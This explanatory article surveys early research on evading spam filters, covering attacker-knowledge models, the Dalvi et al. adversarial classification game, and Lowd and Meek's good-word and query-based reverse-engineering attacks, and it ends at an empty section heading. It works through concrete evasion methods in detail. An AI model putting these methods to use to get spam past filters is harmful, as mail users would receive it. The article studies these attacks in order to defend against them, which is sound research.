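# How early evasion attacks on spam, malware and PDF classifiers described what the attacker knows

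## What does an attacker need to know to get past a filter?

An evasion attack changes a malicious email or file so that a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes, labels it harmless. The attacker acts after training and does not change the classifier. Researchers have studied such attacks on spam filters, network intrusion detectors and malicious PDF detectors. How hard the attack is depends a good deal on what the attacker knows about the classifier, which has several parts the attacker could learn about.

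### How a filter comes to be

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a simple spam filter. Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 ordinary ones, split them into tokens (mostly words, along with scraps of headers and HTML), and counted how often each token appeared in each set. From these counts he calculated the probability that a message containing a given token was spam. The probability was 0.99 for "madam" but 0.01 for "perl", since Graham got a lot of mail about programming and spammers rarely wrote about it. To classify a new message, the filter used Bayes' rule to combine the fifteen token probabilities furthest from 0.5, and treated the message as spam if the result exceeded 0.9.

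Other classifiers are built in much the same way. Someone collects labelled examples, the training data (D), and decides which properties of an email or file to measure, the feature set (X). Graham used tokens, and a PDF detector might use counts of certain keywords in the file. The designer picks a learning algorithm (f), which turns the examples into a decision rule. Training then sets the numbers in that rule, the parameters (w), and the operator chooses a threshold above which the classifier blocks the email or file.

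For a good many spam filters the end product is just a list of weights and a threshold. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, show this for naive Bayes, which they call the most popular kind of spam filter, and which treats each word as an independent piece of evidence. If the filter scores only the words that are present, the weight of a word is

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

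that is, the logarithm of how many times more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. Words typical of spam get positive weights and words typical of ordinary mail get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights and compares the sum with the threshold. Graham's rule turns into the same kind of sum once one takes logarithms, except that only fifteen tokens count.

A filter with six words is enough to see what follows from this. Suppose that training has produced these weights:

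| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| cheap | +2.0 |
| mortgage | +1.5 |
| meeting | −1.6 |
| thesis | −1.1 |
| regards | −0.4 |
| hello | −0.2 |

With natural logarithms, +2.0 means that "cheap" is about seven times as common in spam as in ordinary mail, and −1.6 means that "meeting" is about five times as common in ordinary mail as in spam. The filter blocks any message that scores above 1.0 and ignores words it has no weight for. The spam "cheap mortgage" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it.

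The threshold is a compromise between catching spam and letting legitimate mail through. A bank's note to a customer that contains "mortgage", "regards" and "hello" scores 0.9 and gets through. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.5, the filter would catch more spam but would also block that note. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds of their test filters so that 10% of legitimate mail was classified as spam. That rate is high, but they attributed part of it to users who had labelled messages wrongly or who disagreed about what spam is.

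### What an attacker could learn at each step

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) matches what an attacker might know to these design steps. The attacker might have some or all of the training data. She might know the features, for instance that the filter counts words, and which words it counts. She might know the learning algorithm, or she might have the trained weights and the threshold, which she needs to tell how many harmless words are enough. The fifth item, feedback, is available only once the filter is running. The attacker submits a message, called a query, and sees whether the filter lets it through.

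Some of these are much easier to get than others. The source code and features of SpamBayes, a free spam filter, were public, so anyone could learn its algorithm, but its users' mail was private. Graham thought this was the great strength of training a filter on one person's mail. He received a lot of mail containing the word "Lisp", a programming language, and no spam that did, so the word worked as a sort of password. A spammer with his program's complete source code would still not know to include it. One spam did get past his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the name of a friend of his, but he pointed out that it would probably have failed against someone who did not specialise in programming languages.

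The five items are not independent. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker who knows the algorithm f, the feature space X and the data D completely can rebuild the exact classifier. That attacker therefore also has the weights w, unless the training used secret randomness. An attacker who already has the weights gains little for evasion by stealing the training mail.

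### Evasion, poisoning, and what the attacker is after

In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data to produce a faulty classifier. Huang and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, which retrains on user-labelled mail. The attacker sends messages containing a huge vocabulary, perhaps the whole dictionary of the victim's language. When the user marks them as spam and the filter retrains, it raises the spam score of every word in them, and ordinary mail starts going to the spam folder. Nelson, a co-author, had earlier reported that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the filter unusable.

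In the six-word filter, such messages might raise the weight of "meeting" from −1.6 to −0.8. A colleague's email containing "cheap" and "meeting" would then score 1.2 instead of 0.4, and the filter would block it. In an evasion attack, the spammer would change the spam and leave the weights as they were.

Writers in the field have not always distinguished evasion from poisoning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) uses the name "Bayesian poisoning" for spam to which the sender has added words typical of legitimate mail. Getting such a message past a trained filter is evasion, and it becomes poisoning only if the filter later learns from the message.

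Biggio and colleagues specify three things about an attacker, including what she knows and what her goal is. A spammer usually wants the filter to accept a bad message, while the SpamBayes attacker wanted to cause so many false alarms that the victim would switch the filter off. An attacker may also want to extract private information about the people whose data was used for training. An attacker who only wants to evade the filter can still choose how far below the threshold to aim. A message just under the threshold will be caught if the operator tightens it slightly, so Biggio and colleagues model an attacker who makes the message's score as low as she can.

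The remaining factor is the attacker's capability, meaning what she can change and how much of it. A spammer controls the text of a message but, as Huang and colleagues note, not the information that mail relays add or the exact time it arrives. Even the text is constrained, because it still has to sell something.

An attacker who can change a message without limit needs to know little more about the six-word filter than its four harmless words. Adding all four to "cheap mortgage" brings the score to 0.2, so the message gets through even if the attacker doesn't know the weights. Real filters are bigger (Lowd and Meek's had just under 290,000 features), and every added word makes the message longer and the pitch weaker. We therefore assume that the spammer keeps "cheap mortgage" as it is, can only add words, and adds as few as possible.

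### Four attackers and one spam

An attacker who knows the filter's weights can work out which words to add to her spam without sending the filter anything beforehand. The message scores 3.5 and must score 1.0 or less to get through, so she needs to lower the score by at least 2.5. No single word lowers it that much, but adding "meeting" and "thesis" together lowers it by 2.7, to 0.8.

Another attacker knows only that the four words are harmless, which amounts to part of the feature set and the signs of the weights. He adds two of them at random, and there are six pairs he might pick:

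| Words added | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| meeting, thesis | 0.8 | passes |
| meeting, regards | 1.5 | blocked |
| meeting, hello | 1.7 | blocked |
| thesis, regards | 2.0 | blocked |
| thesis, hello | 2.2 | blocked |
| regards, hello | 2.9 | blocked |

He succeeds in one case out of six. If he adds three words, he succeeds in two cases out of four, since he needs both "meeting" and "thesis" among them. Even this attacker is fairly well informed compared with real spammers. Lowd and Meek found that random dictionary words had a slightly positive average weight in their filters, so adding them made a spam look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing it.

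The third attacker has the same four words and can also send test messages. Adding one word at a time to the full spam teaches him nothing, because the filter blocks "cheap mortgage meeting", which scores 1.9, just as it blocks "cheap mortgage hello". He needs to start from a message that is only just spam, so he sends "cheap" alone, which scores 2.0 and is blocked. Then he adds each harmless word to it in turn. "Cheap meeting" (0.4) and "cheap thesis" (0.9) pass, while "cheap regards" (1.6) and "cheap hello" (1.8) are blocked. After five queries he knows the two strong words, and when he adds both to his real spam, it gets through.

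The attacker still doesn't know the weights, only that "meeting" and "thesis" each lower the score by at least 1.0. That guarantees a total reduction of 2.0, and he needs 2.5. Adding both words works here because they actually lower the score by 2.7. If their weights had been −1.2 and −1.1, the filter would have given the same five answers, but the message with both words would have scored 1.2 and failed to get past it. A careful attacker therefore uses a sixth query to test that message.

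Lowd and Meek tested attacks on two filters trained on Hotmail users' messages. Their program changes a legitimate message into a spam message, one word at a time, until the filter labels it spam. It then tries dictionary words on that message, which is only barely on the spam side. Attackers who could query the filter needed to add 30 words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. Attackers without any feedback could do it with 150 words or fewer, by choosing words that were common in public collections of English and rare in spam. In a separate paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek proved results about how many queries an attacker needs.

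The last attacker can neither see the weights nor send queries, but she knows the features and the type of classifier. She collects her own mail (surrogate data) and uses it to train a surrogate classifier, which she can study offline for as long as she likes. Suppose her mail comes mostly from offices, where everyone signs off with "regards" and few people mention a thesis. Her surrogate then ranks the words meeting, regards, thesis, hello, whereas the real order is meeting, thesis, regards, hello. She adds words from the top of her list. The spam's score is 1.9 after one word, 1.5 after two and 0.4 after three, which is low enough to pass.

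So she needs three words, while the attacker with the weights needed two. If she may add only two, she does worse than the random guesser, who has a one in six chance, because her list always gives her a wrong pair. With three words she always succeeds, and he succeeds half the time. She gets no answers from the filter, so she cannot know that three is the right number, and a prudent attacker in her position would add one or two more for safety. Later experiments measured how well surrogates of this sort work against real detectors.

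### Which attacker to plan for

Someone who builds a filter has to decide which attackers to defend against. Graham held that anyone proposing a spam filter must be able to say how well spammers would do "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing". Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the design of a system and let its security rest on the key alone. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces this rule to an 1883 article on military ciphers.

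A spam filter has no part that is obviously its secret key. The key may be the weights, or the user's private mail, as Graham half suggested with his password. An attacker can partly learn either one by sending queries or collecting similar mail. Saying only that the attacker does or does not "know the system" therefore leaves most of what the attacker knows unspecified, and for some years papers on evasion said little more than that. Later papers listed the kinds of knowledge separately, then grouped them into perfect, limited and zero knowledge.

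## Why did the first formal model assume that the attacker knows everything?

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) wanted to end a cycle in spam filtering. Spammers inserted harmless words or broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, people rebuilt the filter by hand, and spammers found another trick. The researchers wanted to compute the spammer's best attack in advance and build a filter that accounts for it. To make that calculation possible, they assumed that each side knows everything relevant about the other.

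### The game

The paper describes a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. For spam, one can think of them as a filter designer and a spammer. The designer learns a decision rule from training examples. The spammer may replace each spam message x with a changed version, A(x). He cannot alter legitimate mail and does not change the training examples, so this is evasion rather than poisoning.

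The designer receives a utility U_C for each decision, positive when the filter is right and negative when it is wrong, and may have a cost for measuring a feature. Measuring takes almost no resources for email, but in counter-terrorism it can take a lot of people and equipment. The spammer receives a utility U_A when a spam gets through, and has a cost W_i for changing feature i. If the changes cost more than he gains by fooling the filter, he leaves the message alone.

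The usual solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists in a special case, where each change to a message either has a fixed cost or is impossible. They gave up on computing one in general, because a strategy for the designer is a decision for every possible message. With only six yes-or-no word features, there are 64 possible messages and 2^64 possible filters, about 18 billion billion. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they called "highly unrealistic" in this setting.

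In the model, the filter's designer and the spammer take turns. The designer first trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter as if nobody were tampering with the mail. The spammer then works out his best attack on that filter, and the designer builds a new filter that is optimal against that attack. Most of the paper covers only this single attack and response.

Two assumptions determine what the spammer knows and believes when he makes his move. Under Assumption 1, "Complete Information", both players know all the costs and utilities. They also know the naive Bayes model that the designer learned, including which features it uses, how common spam is, and how probable each feature value is in spam and in legitimate mail. In the terms of the previous section, the spammer knows the features X, the algorithm f and the parameters w, so he doesn't need the training data D. Under Assumption 2, he believes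 that the designer is unaware of him, so he expects to face the ordinary naive Bayes filter and does not anticipate a second one.

### Finding the cheapest disguise

The filter scores a message x by its log-odds of being spam, LO(x), which is a sum of weights like the six-word filter's, plus a constant for how common spam is. The threshold for blocking follows from the designer's utilities. In the experiments she gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each spam message she let through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message she blocked. With a loss of 10, blocking has the higher expected utility only when the odds that a message is spam exceed 11 to 2, so the filter has to be about 85% sure. With a loss of 1,000, it has to be 99.8% sure.

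The amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold is its gap. To get a spam through, the spammer must lower its score by at least the gap, as cheaply as he can. For each change he could make, let δ be 1 if he makes it and 0 if he doesn't, and let ΔLO be the amount by which it lowers the score. His problem is then:

minimise Σ W δ, subject to Σ ΔLO δ ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value per feature

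This is an integer linear programme, because costs and reductions add up and δ can only be a whole number. Dalvi and colleagues call its solution the minimum cost camouflage of x. The spammer sends the camouflaged message if the camouflage costs him less than he gains by getting through, and the original otherwise.

If every added word costs the same, the problem is easy. He adds the most legitimate-looking word first, then the next, until the message passes. Unequal costs make it hard. Suppose that the gap is 2.5, that he pays by the character, and that he has three words to choose from:

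| Word | Lowers the score by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| conference | 2.6 | 10 |
| lemma | 1.5 | 5 |
| syntax | 1.2 | 6 |

"Lemma" gives the attacker the most per character, 0.3, and "conference" comes next. If he adds words in that order, he uses 15 characters. "Lemma" and "syntax" together would be enough, at 11 characters, and so would "conference" alone, at 10. With thousands of words he cannot try every combination, and no shortcut is sure to find the best one. The problem contains the knapsack problem, which is to pack a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit. It is therefore NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

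Dalvi and colleagues got round this by rounding the scores to whole units and using dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and builds the larger ones from them. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w units using only the first i words. Then:

F(i, w) = the smaller of F(i−1, w) and cost_i + F(i−1, w − reduction_i)

The first option leaves word i out and the second puts it in. F is zero when no further reduction is needed, and infinite when some is still needed but no words are left. In the example, with units of 0.1, the spammer needs F(3, 25). Leaving out "syntax" gives F(2, 25), which is 10. Including it costs 6 plus F(2, 13), or 6 + 5 = 11. He chooses the lower total, 10, and adds "conference".

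The program stores and reuses each answer, so the work grows at most in proportion to the number of feature values times the gap in units. Finer rounding can bring the result as close to the true optimum as needed, but it increases the number of units and therefore the work.

### How the filter answers

The designer knows the spammer's costs and gains, so she can do the same calculation and predict what he will send. When a message x′ arrives, she needs the probability that a spam message would look like x′ after the spammer's changes. She adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that he would have turned into x′, including x′ itself if he would have sent it unchanged. The other terms in Bayes' rule stay the same because he alters only spam. She then picks the decision with the higher expected utility.

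There are too many possible originals to check them all, but a spammer who wants to add as few characters as possible makes no unnecessary changes. If the message would still pass the filter without the word "syntax", the spammer would not have added it. The designer can therefore consider only changes that, if undone, would cause the filter to classify the message as spam. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues counted only originals that differed from x′ in a single feature. This underestimates the total, but they found that it worked well.

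Oddly, the formula makes the new filter accept some blatant spam. Suppose the first filter blocks a spam message that was worth disguising. According to the model, the spammer would never send it unchanged. It can't be a disguised version of another spam either, because the first filter would have accepted any disguise. The model therefore gives it zero probability as spam, and the new filter lets it through, even though the same filter catches disguised spam. The same reasoning benefits legitimate mail, because a legitimate message that happens to look like spam now gets delivered.

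### What the experiments found

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on two collections. Ling-Spam holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams sent to the list. Email-Data holds 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs, and 789 spams. The spammer gained 20 for each spam that got through and could change a message in three ways, each with a penalty. He could add words at 1 per word, add words at 0.1 per character, or replace words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary at 1 per word.

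These are the numbers of spam messages, out of 481 in Ling-Spam, that got through. "Penalty" is what the designer loses by blocking a legitimate message.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter, penalty 10 | Adversary-aware filter, penalty 10 | Ordinary filter, penalty 1,000 | Adversary-aware filter, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – | 165 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
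| Adds words, pays by length | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Uses synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter reduced the number that got through to about its level before the attack. It blocked no legitimate mail, except for one message in the synonym test with the lowest penalty, while the ordinary filter blocked one or two legitimate messages.

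Dalvi and colleagues mainly report average utility per message, which has a maximum of 1.0. Going by their error counts at a penalty of 10, the ordinary filter scored about 0.93 on untouched mail and 0.66 once the spammer added words, while the adversary-aware filter scored 0.94 on the same attacked mail. At a penalty of 1,000, the figures are 0.54, 0.32 and 0.89. Nearly all of the gap between 0.54 and 0.89 comes from one legitimate message that the ordinary filter blocked. On Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam, the attacks pushed the ordinary filter's utility below zero.

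The spammer in these tests behaves exactly as the designer expects and has the costs she assumed. He also bases his strategy on plain naive Bayes and not on the adaptive filter that Dalvi and colleagues propose, a simplification that Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton point out in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. So the 93 spams got past a defence the spammer didn't know about.

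Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, in which the spammer has to respond to each new filter without being told how it works. He trains a naive Bayes model on the labels that the new filter gave to the last round's mail, and attacks that model, which would now be called a surrogate classifier. The researchers found that this model performed much like the filter it copied.

The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its utility alternated between two values. Once the spammer had added a set of good words to his spam, they stopped counting as good. He dropped them for the next round, so they counted as good again, and he went back to using them.

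### Why they chose complete information, and what they conceded

Dalvi and colleagues justify the assumption as "standard in game theory", but their calculation also depends on it. The spammer needs the classifier's weights to work out the reductions in his integer programme, and the designer's utilities to work out the gap. The designer needs the spammer's costs to predict his disguises. If either had only estimates, there would be no single best attack to compute or to respond to.

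They conceded that players are unlikely to know all this in practice, but thought it plausible that each could make a rough guess at the other's parameters "(and, indeed, its own)". They left incomplete information to future work, where the players would have to learn about each other and the best strategies would have to tolerate imprecise knowledge. They also mentioned that real adversaries often act suboptimally, which matters because of how the new filter treats undisguised spam.

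### Two kinds of objection

Complete information combines two separate claims, that the spammer knows the filter and that the designer knows the spammer. Critics have gone after both.

A year after Dalvi and colleagues' paper, Lowd and Meek challenged the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. They wrote that this is "rarely true in practice" because adversaries have to learn about the classifier through some mixture of prior knowledge, observation and experiment. In their model, the attacker learns about the filter by sending it queries. Their theory still assumes that he knows the features and can construct a message with any combination of feature values, which they admit is an idealisation.

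Kantarcioglu and colleagues defended the second claim. In the game they study, each player knows the other's utility function, which they consider reasonable for spam because of publicly available data. That seems too generous, because public collections show what spam looks like but reveal little about how much money a spammer loses by changing a message to get past a filter. The results of their simulations depend heavily on that loss. With the two kinds of filtering error weighted equally, the adversary's gain was 0.19 if he changed nothing and 0.50 if he could disguise his spam without losing profit. When changes reduced his profit, even at the lower of the two rates they tried, his gain was only 0.20.

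Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, reject this shared knowledge as unrealistic in security, and note that Dalvi and colleagues had questioned it themselves. They use adversarial risk analysis, which supports one side of a conflict by treating the opponent's decisions as random. The designer doesn't need to know the spammer's exact cost of adding a word, such as 0.5. She can give a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and do the same for his other values and beliefs. A program then draws 1,000 imaginary spammers from these ranges, computes the best attack for each, and counts how often a given spam message x becomes x′. The designer uses that frequency to weight x when she sums over the messages that could have become x′. Under shared knowledge every weight would be 1 or 0, which gives the formula of Dalvi and colleagues.

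Naveiro and colleagues tested this on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add one word to each spam. Ordinary naive Bayes let through 50% of the spam and was 76% accurate, while their filter let through 18% and was 92% accurate. They also compared their filter with the shared-knowledge filter when the spammer's estimate of his chances of being blocked differed from what the designer assumed. The two did about equally well when the difference was small. When it was large, the shared-knowledge filter got worse, while theirs stayed above 87% accuracy in every setting. However, a designer who allowed for a lot of uncertainty against a predictable spammer did worse than one who assumed she could predict him. In both versions of this test the spammer's estimates scattered around the designer's guess, so the results show that her filter tolerates noise, but not what happens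 if her guess is wrong on average.

Another way to relax the assumption is a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information and the other has beliefs about it. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) uses one to model a defender who is unsure of the attacker's payoff. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues object that such games still require both players to have the same prior beliefs, which is hardly more realistic for enemies.

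This later work on the designer's uncertainty largely keeps the original assumption about what the spammer knows. In their main experiment, Naveiro and colleagues gave him the true probability that the filter would block his message, as a worst case. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the spammer knew the features, the word probabilities, the costs and the utilities, and their theory gave no strategy for a spammer who lacked any of these. Their paper did not consider a spammer who knows which words the filter counts but not their weights, or who knows the weights only roughly. A designer therefore cannot use their model to work out which of these items she would gain most by keeping secret.

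## How much can an attacker learn by sending messages and watching the result?

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Real spammers don't, so they can either add words without knowing whether the words will help, or send test messages and note which ones arrive.

### Adding words and hoping

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), tried adding words without any feedback. They took a short spam advertising a program that removes spyware and added between 10 and 400 random words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. For one set they drew the words from a dictionary, and for another from a list of common English words, minus the spammy ones. They ran all the versions through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they had trained on mail from public collections. SpamBayes can label a message spam, legitimate or unsure. These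 are its labels for each 1,000 messages:

| Words added | Dictionary: spam | Dictionary: unsure | Dictionary: legitimate | Common: spam | Common: unsure | Common: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 | 63 | 0 | 772 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 484 | 516 | 0 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 978 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

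A hundred common words did better than 400 dictionary words. CRM114, however, caught every message, and the common words actually raised its spam scores.

Wittel and Wu tested only one spam message against two filters, and they wanted larger tests. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, noted in Virus Bulletin that critics had objected that the test messages carried little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. In his own test against POPFile's Bayesian engine, adding random words to spam got only 0.04% of it delivered.

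### A second filter that learned from the first

Graham-Cumming also tried the attack with feedback, and presented both tests at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. The messages carried a web bug, an image that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when someone opens the message, so he could tell which ones got through. Whenever one did, he used its added words to train another Bayesian filter. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam past the target filter.

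The "evil" filter was in effect a surrogate classifier, and he trained it only on feedback. Learning this way was slow. If random words succeeded as rarely here as in his test without feedback, only about four of the 10,000 messages got through.

The words were also peculiar to him, as "Lisp" was to Graham. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and one poster in *spam classification breaker* (2004), a Python mailing list thread, guessed that he had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there. The same poster described an easier trick, seen very rarely in real spam. The spammer replies to something the victim posted on a public mailing list and quotes it in full, so the spam almost certainly contains words that count as legitimate for that victim.

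With either method the spammer has to work on each victim separately. Graham-Cumming called his own attack impractical, and a user can stop it by switching off remote images.

### Good words for a shared filter

A filter that many people share is a better target, because one list of words works against every user. Lowd and Meek attacked two such filters from Hotmail, both trained on the same 500,000 labelled messages. One was naive Bayes. The other, maximum entropy or "maxent", also gives each word a weight and compares the total with a threshold, but its training sets all the weights together to predict the labels well. Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a list of words whose weights total −1 will then get half of the blocked spam through.

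They called an attack passive if the spammer got no feedback and active if he could send test messages. Random dictionary words backfired, as mentioned earlier. Common words from news stories, written English, speech or Usenet discussion groups helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that were common in one of these collections and rare in a public archive of spam worked much better:

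| Source of the common words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 257 | 149 |

Lowd and Meek's figure of 150 words or fewer assumes the best collection for each filter. A spammer could not have known which collection was best unless he knew the learning algorithm and could experiment on his own copy. If he had guessed Reuters, he would have needed 735 words against the maxent filter. Spoken English was the safest choice because it required at most 256 words against either filter.

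This attacker ranks words by how much more common they are in ordinary English than in spam. Naive Bayes uses nearly the same calculation, so the attacker is in effect training a surrogate classifier on news stories and a spam archive.

An active attacker tests dictionary words on a barely-spam message. In the simpler attack, First-N, he keeps every word that makes the message pass and stops when he has enough. He learns which words are good but not which are best. In the six-word filter from earlier, "cheap meeting" and "cheap thesis" both passed, so he could not tell that "meeting" was the stronger word.

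The Best-N attack tells good words apart by strength by adding spammy words to the message. If the filter also gives "offer" a weight of +0.5, "cheap offer meeting" scores 0.9 and passes, while "cheap offer thesis" scores 1.4 and the filter blocks it. The attacker repeats this with other spammy words to narrow his list down to the strongest good words.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maxent | Queries |
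|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best collection | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Which filter is easier to beat depends on what the attacker knows. Without feedback, the spammer needed fewer words against naive Bayes. With feedback, he needed far fewer against maxent, although maxent was more accurate before any attack, letting through 31% less spam. Maxent puts more weight on individual words. Its strongest good word provided 63% of what the median spam needed to get past the filter, against 13% for the strongest one in naive Bayes. Feedback lets the attacker find the few strongest words, which he would mostly miss by guessing.

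Whether sending test messages is worthwhile depends on how much mail the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### The cheapest disguise

A list of good words gets spam through, but the spammer cannot tell whether another disguise would have spoiled the message less. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek studied how to find the disguise with the lowest cost for one particular message. Their attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of their values. He has a cost function a(x), which measures how much worse a changed message x is for him than his ideal message, xᵃ. He also has one message that the filter blocks, x⁺, and one that it passes, x⁻. He does not know the weights, the threshold or the training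 data, but he can query the filter as often as he likes.

The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the cost of the cheapest message that gets through:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0

Here c is the filter, and c(x) = 0 means that it labels x harmless. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters ACRE learnable (short for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some algorithm can find a message of minimal cost for every filter in the class. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the description of the filter and the two starting messages. If the algorithm guarantees only a message whose cost is at most k times the minimum, the class is ACRE k-learnable.

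The polynomial limit on queries rules out trying every possible message, since a filter that checks for 23,000 words distinguishes 2^23,000 of them. The attacker needs only one message that passes the filter and differs little from the one he wants to send, so he does not have to reconstruct the filter.

With some filters, an attacker who can send test messages still has no efficient way to find the best message that gets through. If a filter passes exactly two messages and the attacker starts with the one less useful to him, he can find the other only by a lucky guess or by searching exponentially many messages. A filter is much easier to learn if it blocks only messages with one particular combination of words present and absent. The attacker can take his blocked message, add or remove one word at a time, and see which changes let it through. With n words, he learns the whole rule in n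 queries.

Most of the paper is about linear filters, the kind with weights and a threshold, and about costs that add up:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. A spammer would presumably put a higher price on removing the name of his product than on removing most other words.

### Features that can take any value

Suppose a filter measures three quantities, A, B and C, and blocks a message if 2A − B − 3C is more than 2. The attacker does not know the weights or the threshold. His ideal spam has A = 8, B = 0 and C = 0, and he has seen a legitimate message with A = 1, B = 4 and C = 2 pass the filter.

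The attacker begins with the spam and changes one feature at a time to match the legitimate message. Setting B to 4 brings the score to 12, and then setting C to 2 brings it to 6, so the filter blocks both versions. When he also sets A to 1, the score falls to −8 and the message passes. The last two versions differ only in A, and lowering A got the message through, so A must have a positive weight. Lowd and Meek call such a pair of messages a sign witness, and with n features the attacker needs at most n queries to find one.

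He then looks for the border between the two messages. With B at 4 and C at 2, he tries values of A between 1 and 8, halving the interval each time, and finds that the filter starts blocking just above A = 6. He sets A to 5, which puts the message on the passing side of the border by the weight of one unit of A. Lowering B by 2 brings the message back to the border, so a unit of B weighs half as much as a unit of A, in the opposite direction. With B back at 4, lowering C by two-thirds of a unit also brings the message to the border, so a unit of C weighs one and a half times as much as a unit of A, also in the opposite direction.

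The attacker uses line searches. He changes one feature by larger and larger steps until the label changes, then locates the border by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. He ends up with weights of 1, −½ and −1½, which are half the real weights of 2, −1 and −3. The difference in scale doesn't affect his choice.

With additive costs, the attacker needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other would cost more for the same reduction. If a unit of A costs him 4, a unit of B 1 and a unit of C 2, the ratios of weight to cost are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. He goes back to his ideal spam and raises C until the message passes, at C = 4.67 and a cost of 9.33. The same reduction would have cost 14 with B and 28 with A.

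A line search finds the border only approximately, but greater precision takes few extra queries. Lowd and Meek proved that linear filters with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable, so an attacker can get as close as he likes to the smallest change that evades the filter.

### Words that are either there or not

Most features in a spam filter record whether a word is present, so an attacker cannot vary them gradually, as a line search requires. He may not even be able to find out whether a word affects the classification. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word has a sign witness (two messages that differ only in that word and are classified differently) is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check.

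The proof turns subset sum, a problem known to be hard, into a filter. The problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a set add up to exactly a given target. For example, a filter might have three words that weigh 3, 5 and 9, a fourth that weighs 0.5, and a rule that blocks messages scoring above 12. A message with the words weighing 3 and 9 scores 12 and passes, but adding the fourth word gets it blocked. If the threshold is 13 instead, the fourth word never changes the label of any message, because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 13. Deciding whether the fourth word matters therefore requires solving subset sum, which is hard when there are many words, even for someone who knows all the weights.

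If every changed word counts equally, the attacker can find a disguise that changes few words without settling such questions. He starts from the legitimate message and lists the changes that separate it from his ideal spam. He undoes each change if the message still passes the filter without it. He also tries replacing two changes with a single new one, and keeps the replacement if the message still passes. He stops when neither step works any more.

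The attacker may stop too early. Suppose his spam originally scored 2.0 above the threshold, and he has disguised it with three words that each lower the score by 0.7. Two other words would be enough, because each lowers the score by 1.0. But if he drops one of his three words, the other two lower the score by only 1.4, and if he swaps two of them for one of the stronger words, the total is 1.7. Neither change lowers the score enough, so he keeps all three words.

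The attacker cannot get stuck with five changes, though. If he cannot drop any of the five, then any four of them lower the score by less than 2.0, and the weakest two of those four lower it by less than 1.0. He can swap those two for a single word that lowers it by 1.0, and the message still passes. Lowd and Meek's proof extends this argument to any number of words and shows that the attacker never ends up with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Linear filters with yes-or-no features are therefore ACRE 2-learnable, provided that every change counts equally.

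### The attack on the Hotmail filters

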